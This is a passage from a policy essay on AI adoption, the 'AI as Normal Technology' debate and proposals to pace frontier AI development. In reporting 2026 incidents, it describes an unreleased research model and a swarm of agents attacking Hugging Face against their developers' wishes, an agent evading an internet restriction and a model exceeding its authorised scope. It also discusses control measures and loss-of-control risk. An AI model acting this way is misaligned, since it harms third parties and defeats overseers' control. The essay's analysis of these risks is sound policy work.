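Shiva Goel and Matt Pearl apply the argument to a whole economy in CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap*. They compare AI with the early car industry. French and German engineers led at first, but poor roads and high prices meant that only the wealthy bought cars. In the United States, the assembly line, higher wages and road-building created a mass market, and Europe fell behind. Goel and Pearl praise the Trump administration for easing shortages of chips and energy, but think these efforts will succeed only if the rest of the economy supplies enough demand. The comparison also leaves room for a supply-side explanation, since the assembly line made cars cheaper by improving production.

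They give three reasons why the market would produce too little demand: spillovers, unequal information, and wide variation in how firms use AI. Suppose the wholesaler spends a year working out how to redesign its approvals. Its rivals can copy the new process or hire the clerk who led the project. The wholesaler pays the whole cost and keeps only part of the benefit, so it may sensibly decide not to begin. A small firm that can't tell good AI products from bad ones may put off buying any. In factories, suppliers often have to fit software, equipment and working practices to each site, so they can't simply sell one firm's solution to the next.

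These are standard economic reasons for government help, and they hold even if every firm acts sensibly. They show that adoption could be too slow, but not by how much, and CSIS concedes that gaps in demand are hard to quantify. It points out that recent American growth has come largely from building data centres, and that there is comparatively little evidence of enough uses to justify the spending. An investor could instead conclude from the same facts that companies have built too much. More demand would be the right remedy only if the additional uses were worth what they cost to supply.

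Goel and Pearl are particularly concerned about China, which in August 2025 set a target of 90% AI adoption by 2030. They want American colleges to train young people to install AI at local firms. They also suggest that how quickly each economy puts its models to use may matter more than which country has the better frontier models.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding develops this idea into a theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the lasting advantage goes to the country that spreads general-purpose technologies through the most sectors, even if others made the key inventions. This challenges the common view that countries rise by dominating an important new industry while it is young and profitable. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy as new machine-making methods spread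 through its industries. In the 1980s Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead. Ding attributes such differences largely to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant inventors.

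Applied to AI, the theory implies that a country gains more from training thousands of people who can connect a model to an accounting system than from a few months' lead on benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Ding for the claim that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations, and that this has large effects on their power and growth. But the theory concerns a country's position relative to others, so it doesn't show how much everyone would gain from faster adoption. It also draws on cases in which other countries could eventually buy or copy the invention. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes the contrary belief that the first country whose AI can improve itself might gain a lasting lead. If that is right, invention would matter more than it did with electricity, and a country that had concentrated on diffusion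 could end up dependent on another country's models.

### A technology like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the argument from time in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that "normal" is the wrong word if machines are to replace people in much of human endeavour within a few decades. In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan accepts that AI may transform work on the scale of the industrial revolutions but denies that it will do so in a year or two.

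Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They and their colleagues compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex methods are rare, partly because their failures are hard to anticipate.

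A hospital that waits for independent tests before buying a tool to predict disease is slow for a good reason. Epic, a hospital software company, made a tool to predict sepsis that appeared highly accurate in the company's own tests. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, that is an excellent clue that a patient has sepsis, but a warning that depends on the doctor having started treatment comes too late to be useful.

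These examples were deliberately drawn from consequential decisions, and they mostly concern predictions about individuals. They are therefore weaker evidence about how fast offices will use language models to draft letters, where an error usually does little harm. For ordinary work, Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on history and on how organisations learn. Much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten, so developers may have to discover what works separately in each sector, or even in each company. Electric power stations had been running for nearly 40 years before their effect on productivity became clear.

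They also think people overestimate what today's models can do. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, far more than the skills of practising it. Preparing a legal filing is harder to test than a task with one correct answer, because it involves judgement and good lawyers can disagree about strategy. It would also change the profession more if AI could do it. This is an objection to the argument from waste, because OpenAI supports its claim of unused capability with its own benchmark, GDPval, on which GPT-5.2 matched professionals on about 70% of 1,320 tasks. If such tests exaggerate what a model can do in a real office, some of that unused capability does not exist.

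The essay's most important claim for AI policy is that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI and secondarily from developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's impact. On this view, whatever developers train, society faces the consequences only as fast as people use it. If some dangers instead arise as soon as a model has the capability to cause them, slow adoption gives no protection from those dangers.

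### From slow diffusion to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that gradual adoption makes AI safer because organisations give a tool more authority only after it has proved itself in less important work. They imagine someone telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. On this view, an AI that dangerously misunderstands its instructions fails early, when it can do little harm.

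Customers and regulators can punish careless companies too. The self-driving car company Waymo was reportedly cautious and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and later closed. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this did not happen with social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused a particular harm and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others social media. This concession is significant because a long period of adoption helps only if people can recognise the harm during it.

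They doubt that training models to refuse harmful requests will prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender plans to use it for marketing or to steal passwords. They would rather protect the recipient, with filters that catch suspicious messages, browsers that block fraudulent sites and systems that limit what an intruder can reach. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

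These protections are examples of resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience partly because nobody can reliably estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. Better early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would be useful whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers, restricting chip exports or banning open-weight models.

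"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models, would be hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so a government would need ever harsher measures to maintain the limits. It also warns that with fewer models in use, one flaw could affect everyone at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and that a society relying on keeping models out of the wrong hands would be badly prepared when one leaked.

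Open models and wide access to AI give defenders better tools if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while remaining ready to change course. That is hard to do with open models, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been published or leaked, whereas a legislature can repeal a licensing law. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that governments rarely give up such powers in practice, but that is a prediction about politics and could turn out to be wrong.

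Their support for diffusion is also more selective than OpenAI's. They want governments to remove obstacles that protect nobody. In 2000 a US law, the ESIGN Act, made electronic signatures valid and helped online commerce grow. Clear federal rules in 2016 helped the use of small drones grow too. Governments could also publish more of their data and train workers. But they can adopt AI too quickly, as New York City did when it released a chatbot without enough testing and it told businesses to break the law. Regulators should not treat every use of AI in a field such as insurance as equally risky, since deciding a claim has much more serious consequences than reading a scanned form. According to Jotwell, the argument does not count against laws on harms that AI already causes, including deepfakes and lost jobs.

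Narayanan and Kapoor want more adoption but also rely on adoption being slow, and this selectiveness mostly reconciles the two. A hospital can quickly adopt a tool that reads forms and take years over one that diagnoses patients. But this works only if officials can tell useful caution from pointless delay, which is often difficult before anyone has used the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that safety regulation might fail if adoption in important tasks became too fast for regulators to intervene. Closing the overhang everywhere could therefore remove one of their reasons for optimism.

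### Slow growth and fast attacks

In May 2026, Thompson questioned whether slow economic change means that the risks are manageable. He called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest things he had read about AI and agreed that the economy looked normal. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whom AI had seemed likely to displace. But Thompson noted that cars, though they changed the world, did not improve themselves, and he asked what would follow if AI began to build better AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%.

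Later that month the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published a reply in which Kapoor and Narayanan explained why their economic and safety arguments are separate. Their forecast for jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, while their view of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They conceded that attackers can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works.

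Weak productivity growth does not show that AI is safe, because the obstacles that slow legitimate adoption matter much less to criminals. A gang has no auditor to persuade and no approval rules to rewrite. A tool too unreliable for a hospital to use can still help a gang attack one, because the gang can try again even if the tool fails nine times out of ten.

Defenders, meanwhile, often have to adopt something. Let *D* be the number of months that a hospital takes to protect itself after a new hacking capability first appears in a frontier model, and *L* the number of months before attackers get it. The hospital is then exposed for

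*E* = *D* − *L*

months, or not at all if *D* is smaller than *L*. Suppose that attackers get the capability after 6 months, when an open-weight model catches up, and the hospital needs 18 months to buy and install its defences. It is exposed for 12 months. If restrictions delay attackers by another 3 months, the exposure falls to 9. If the hospital halves its own delay, the exposure falls to 3.

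In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open models trail the frontier by at most a few months, so restrictions cannot gain defenders much time. The hospital example supports their preference for resilience only if hospitals are very slow. Three months of restriction removes a quarter of the exposure when the hospital needs 18 months, and all of it when the hospital needs 9. A short delay is most useful to a society already good at defending itself, so restriction and resilience can complement each other. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, writing that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

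Resilience therefore faces the same obstacles as any other kind of adoption. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider poorly defended, are not known for installing new software quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that resilience needs laws, funding and co-operation among many agencies, and they describe the US government as bad at all of this. Restrictions on AI companies are tempting because a president can impose them alone. Slow diffusion helps little if institutions have decades to prepare but use them badly.

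People who see slow adoption as the constraint point to threats that society has survived. When computer worms first spread through the internet, teenagers could knock major websites offline. Software companies responded by improving their products and paying people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find vulnerabilities faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders became their main users. These cases show that defence can catch up after a bad period, but they don't show how much damage a biological attack would do during that period. Deaths in an epidemic are permanent, unlike a browser flaw that a company can patch overnight.

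The strongest part of the reply is about the damage that restricting technology can do. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them and bypasses ordinary democratic procedure. The US government once treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. Nuclear restrictions have been enormously expensive even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, and copying an AI model requires no comparable material. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. That is a fair request, and Thompson had not said which restrictions he wanted.

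*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another 2026 response, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. It stresses the tremendous changes that superintelligent AI may bring and the urgency of governance and technical safety work. The disagreement is then about whether the trend will break, for example because AI soon becomes able to design its successors. Evidence of slow adoption so far, such as the number of offices that used AI last year, cannot settle that.

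Narayanan now states that condition openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July lecture to a machine-learning conference, he said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, where AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves. He added that no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. That is plausible, since hospitals and law firms would still have to reorganise. But the barriers to adoption are much lower inside an AI company, which invents the model, builds the tool and employs the people who use it. Automated AI research could therefore speed up frontier AI development long before it changed the rest of the economy.

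### What the incidents of summer 2026 changed

The July escape directly tested the claim that risk comes mainly from deployment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company had never released was mainly responsible. The attackers' delay *L* was zero because the model itself carried out the attack during testing. A rule about who could buy the model would have made no difference.

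In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that in their original essay they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, because they had played down how uneven its abilities are.

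Many security specialists blamed the incidents on OpenAI's neglect of ordinary precautions, while many safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two. They think known methods of control, which limit and monitor what an agent can do whatever its goals, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that more capable agents will need better methods. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in control research, in turning it into usable tools, and in making sure that companies use them.

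They also claim some support for their older view that dangerous behaviour will emerge gradually enough for society to respond. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. This is evidence that warnings can arrive early, but weaker evidence that they always will, because people can only investigate the incidents they detect, and they would miss an agent that hid its actions well.

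Nothing that happened in July contradicts Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast that the economy will change over decades. But they now describe standards for how AI companies govern themselves as "a key way to pace the frontier", and hope that investment will let methods of control keep up with capabilities. Those standards would apply inside the companies, before anyone adopts a model. And if control has to keep up with capabilities, how fast developers improve their models also matters.

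## The case for slowing frontier development while adoption continues

The research model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had no customers. People who want to pace AI development build much of their case on that fact. They argue that AI causes some harms only once many people use it, but can cause others with a handful of users, or with none outside the company that built it. They therefore want to slow development of the most capable models while hospitals and wholesalers keep adopting existing ones.

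### Harms that wait for adoption and harms that don't

AI mostly displaces workers only after businesses adopt it. A clerk loses her job when her employer gives the work to a model, or when a competitor does so and takes the employer's business. A few large adopters could displace many clerks. For example, a single online bookkeeping company could take over the invoices of 500 wholesalers that have never bought an AI product. But even then, large numbers of clerks would lose their jobs only after models had taken over a large amount of their work.

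People also come to depend on AI over years of use. After five years of automated invoices, the wholesaler may have nobody left who can match a bill to a delivery note, and might have to stop paying suppliers if the vendor withdrew the model. Dependence also makes other dangers harder to deal with, because officials who found a serious flaw in a model would hesitate to switch it off if hospitals and banks relied on it.

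A cyberattack needs only a few people with access to a capable AI model. Suppose 20 gangs have one, and each has a 5% chance of shutting down a hospital network in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If ordinary firms adopted AI half as fast, clerks would keep their jobs for longer, but this probability would not change. It might rise if hospitals were also slow to adopt AI and went without new defences. For a biological attack, one user may be enough. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, note that AI can already design working viral genomes, and they worry that defenders could not produce protective equipment and other countermeasures in time.

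Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer fails to stop it. Wide adoption can make this worse by giving models more accounts and permissions to misuse, but loss of control can happen without it, because developers run their newest models in training and testing long before anyone can buy them.

When AI research is automated, the developer of the AI is also its user. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that speeds up the work of improving AI as automated AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme case, in which AI can do all of that work. A developer could then run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers could improve training methods, data and model designs without waiting for new chip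 factories, so progress might become too fast for society to prepare.

| Harm | Who has to use the model | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | Many employers, or a few large ones | Yes |
| Dependence on AI | Many people and organisations | Yes |
| Cyberattack | A few attackers | No, and slow defenders make it worse |
| Loss of control | The developer alone is enough | Only where it arises from wider deployment |
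| Automated AI research | The developer | No |

Automated research also affects the other rows, because it could bring each new hacking or biological capability sooner. It could concentrate power too. Fist and Khan observe that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress became several times faster, the same delay would leave the public much further behind the companies.

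It is still uncertain how much research AI will take over and how much difference that will make. The Institute for Progress cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and it covered only one project and two people. The institute also cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's own tests suggest that capabilities have begun to grow faster, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Some experts whose views CSET collected see AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

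### The letter of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", which the employees published on 28 July, warns chiefly about automated AI research. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating this research, and that capabilities might then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The paper therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI development.

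The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatures at launch. The total later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count from the first evening:

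| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4% of the staff had signed the letter, and half of those signers came from one company, though the share who signed was higher among senior researchers. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders expect a dangerous acceleration, but weaker evidence that it will happen. The Institute for Progress points out that the letter gives no specific support for its claims.

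Signatories also meant different things by "pacing", even within OpenAI. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Leo Gao wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. They could all sign because they were asking for the ability to slow down and did not have to agree on when to use it.

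Outside critics wanted the signatories to go further. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that they were playing down the danger. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought that nobody at a frontier company should be doing capabilities research. In his view, the situation is so dangerous that it is rational for one company to stop even if others don't, and its stopping would make it easier for them to follow.

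### What to do with the extra time

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter in September by calling for a slowdown now. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

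He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

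The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the co-founder's other uses for the time: running AI companies more carefully, testing models for longer, and studying what happens inside them (interpretability). Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, would also use the time to give outside auditors practice and to prepare for biological attacks.

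The comparison with bacteria raises a difficulty for Amodei. If research on the models of 2023 would have taught us little about those of 2026, research on the models of 2026 may teach us little about their successors. This is a reason to prefer slowing development to pausing it for a long time, since researchers would get some time to study each new level of capability instead of spending all of it on the same models.

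How much time pacing gains depends on how fast models would otherwise improve. Suppose models are 24 months from a critical level of capability at today's rate of progress, but automated research would get them there in 9. Holding progress to today's rate would gain 15 months. Under Ball's kind of pacing, at say one and a half times today's rate, models would reach that level in 16 months, a gain of 7. But if automated research makes no difference, holding progress to today's rate gains nothing, and developers who want an extra year would have to cut the pace by a third.

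Amodei's dates imply a sharper slowdown. If the dangerous swarm is 12 months away at the current pace, delaying it by a year means halving the average pace, and delaying it by two means cutting the pace to a third. That is hard to reconcile with his assurance that progress "will still seem fast", unless the critical level he has in mind is further off.

He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

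1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to that of its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
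3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with narrow subjects such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A speed limit on self-improving AI might come later.

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, giving outside evaluators access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators do not slow development themselves, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. The access may be less complete than Amodei promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

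In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on the plan. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What a measure restricts

Many arguments about "slowing AI" go wrong because people use the phrase for different activities. A government could restrict the training of models, their use inside the company that made them, their release to the public, or how everyone else uses them.

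| What the measure restricts | Example | Harms it can delay or prevent | Effect on existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A cap on computing power for one training run | All of them, where they depend on new capabilities | Better models arrive later |
| Internal use | Human approval before AI changes a training run | Loss of control, automated AI research | None directly |
| Public release | Testing before release, or refusal of hacking requests | Cyberattack, and some job displacement and dependence | New models arrive later or do less |
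| Everyday use | A rule that a doctor must confirm each diagnosis | Job displacement, dependence | Immediate |

Restrictions on internal use fit the argument for pacing best, because they can address automated research without reducing the AI available to hospitals or wholesalers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes minimum safeguards of this kind for companies that use AI to develop AI. Existing laws cover internal use only lightly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish safety frameworks that apply to internal models, but the Institute for Progress says that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced that month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved.

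Delaying public release while training continues does little to reduce the developer's own risks, as the July escape showed. It keeps new hacking abilities from criminals for a time, but also lengthens the developer's private lead over everyone else.

The pauses of 2026 mostly affected activities that customers never see. Axios reported that Altman told interviewers the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In early August, according to Reuters, OpenAI had stopped any internal work on its unreleased model Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes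 a halt to outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

OpenAI affected customers mainly by restricting releases. It began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around an internet restriction. The announcement could cover running models as well as training them, although the Associated Press reported it as a pause in training. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Customers who had hoped to use that model had to wait, but they kept access to the models they already had.

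These cases show that a company can stop some training for a few weeks without cutting off its customers. They don't show what would happen over two years, when investors might lose patience or companies might raise prices. OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves when to resume.

### Moving people and computing power

The Institute for Progress proposes a policy that treats frontier research and adoption separately. The government and companies would agree in advance on thresholds at which automated research becomes too risky. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff out of that research. Some would go to adoption, by running existing models for more customers and building new applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The rest would go to making models safer or society more resilient.

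Under this plan AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The institute doesn't think automated research justifies the limits yet, and its 23 recommendations are preparations. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any such measure should be worth having even if the danger never appears. It also shouldn't slow the spread of existing AI or put more careful companies at a disadvantage.

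Computing power is the easier of the two resources to move. Suppose a developer uses 40 units of it to serve customers, 50 for permitted research and 10 for automated research above the threshold. Banning the last activity would free 10 units, enough to increase the computing power for customers by a quarter. But the developer could add them to its permitted research instead, and probably would if it believed it was racing for a lasting lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested regulating the allocation more directly, by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for alignment and safety.

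Extra computing power would help customers only if they were short of it. A wholesaler waiting for its auditor to accept automated records gains little from cheaper AI.

People are harder to move. A specialist in training methods might happily switch to alignment research or to working on a tool like AlphaFold, which draw on much of the same knowledge, but is unlikely to want a job connecting models to old accounting systems and might instead join a competitor that falls below the threshold. Adoption mostly needs people who know hospitals, warehouses or tax offices, and frontier companies employ few of them.

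The institute writes that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate the shift in resources, and that the US government lacks the institutions to do it. The institute would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. CAISI would write guidelines with the companies and could subsidise computing power for alignment teams. But the institute leaves open whether the government should try to influence how resources are allocated, and does not say how large an incentive a company would need to give up its most promising research.

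Zvi thinks companies would benefit from voluntarily moving resources into safety, and would also sell more. If he is right, they need little persuasion, so why they have not already done it is a puzzle. The most likely explanation is the race described in the July letter, which a modest subsidy would not end.

Moving resources into diffusion could reduce the serious risks on the institute's list, which are attacks with new capabilities, loss of control and concentrated power. But it could also bring job displacement and dependence on AI sooner. A government that adopted the plan would need separate policies for displaced workers.

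### Rivals and enforcement

The most common objection is that China would overtake a slower United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier, with many Chinese developers short of computing power. Suppose the gap is six months. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would be gone in 12 months. If chip restrictions held Chinese developers to three quarters of their present pace, the lead would last 24 months. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models, they would slow down too, because there would be less to copy.

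Amodei therefore combines pacing at home with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants action against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. In a separate paper on competition with China, Anthropic asks for similar controls and for faster adoption of AI in democracies.

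Fist and Khan want to extend the American lead, and a reader of their essay asked how this fits with pacing frontier development. The two are compatible if the United States widens its lead by holding a rival back rather than by developing more advanced AI. But the Institute for Progress also wants the country to have enough electricity and data centres to stay ahead, and developers could use both to go faster.

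Companies face the same problem with one another. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to exceed that speed. The promise would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a competitor that was "demonstrably less cautious". The exception is understandable, but if two companies each considered the other less cautious, neither would be bound. Outside evaluators would have to judge which one was.

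Companies' past promises give little reason to rely on them alone. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, and reminded them that their companies had once said they would stop in dangerous circumstances. Anthropic made its pledge in 2023. According to Semafor, the company dropped it in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

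An agreement between companies also risks breaking competition law. Samuel Hammond, an economist who supports pacing, suggests a consortium with narrow exemptions from that law, so that companies could share safety practices and coordinate delays. He would settle this domestically before addressing China.

An international agreement would require each side to check what the other's chips were doing without seeing its secrets. Fist and colleagues describe several methods, including spot checks of calculations and power meters that show what kind of work a data centre is doing. None is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. Without better methods, inspectors might be able to confirm that a data centre was switched off, but not that a running one was serving hospitals rather than training a successor model. Fist and colleagues warn that "pacing" could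 then become a euphemism for pausing. "Plan A", the subject of a Lawfare podcast with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is a detailed attempt to work out how governments could delay superintelligence.

There is no agreed way to measure the speed of frontier development, and a cap on computing power would not limit progress from better methods that automated researchers might find.

### Commercial motives and delayed benefits

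Some critics distrust the people proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race, has had two profitable quarters and is preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to a tension between these leaders' warnings and the money their companies are still raising to build more powerful systems.

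Pacing frontier development might also be good business. Albergotti's Semafor article *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch.

A company can profit from a true warning, so these motives don't settle whether the danger is real, but they do matter to who should set the limits. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he opposes letting a company escape liability just because it complied with an AI law. The details of any law would matter more than his sincerity. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would hold back the leader too, while one that let only companies with a frontier model train new models would protect the leader from competition.

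The harm done by delay is a harder objection to answer. Hospitals could keep using today's models during a slowdown, but they could not use a treatment that only a later model would have discovered. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people could die because of even a one-year delay.

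Supporters of pacing reply that most of them still want rapid progress. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine to the car. If developers would otherwise have sped up enormously, patients might still get new medicines sooner under pacing than they would at today's rate of progress. But they would get them later than if developers had sped up safely, so if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected, pacing will have made patients wait longer than necessary.

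### Computing power that builds up

A slowdown might also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities by letting a computing overhang build up. Suppose the largest training run would normally grow fourfold each year, and a government freezes its size for two years while companies continue to build data centres at the same rate. When the freeze ends, a developer could make its next run 16 times as large. Capabilities that would have arrived in stages might arrive together, and researchers would have no experience with the intermediate models.

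A company that spends the two years using its chips to run models for hospitals and wholesalers could still move many of them back to training when the limit ends. Greater use of existing AI would also bring in money for more chips. The Institute for Progress's plan to shift computing power to AI adoption could therefore enlarge the possible jump afterward, unless customers come to need the chips so much that the company can't take them back.

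A government could lift the limit gradually. In the example, allowing runs to grow fourfold a year after the freeze would prevent the jump, but developers could then easily obtain 16 times the permitted computing power, and any of them could gain a great deal by breaking the rule. A government could instead limit the number of chips, but this would make AI more expensive for everyone, as would the pause on new data centres that Rajan favours.

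The objection is strongest against a long freeze. Less unused computing power builds up under a rule that allows ordinary training and prevents only runaway acceleration by automated researchers. Better methods could still accumulate, though, if researchers kept discovering them but weren't allowed to combine them in a new model. A jump in capability might also be less dangerous after two years of good safety research, so the argument again depends on how well people use the time.

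### What governments have said

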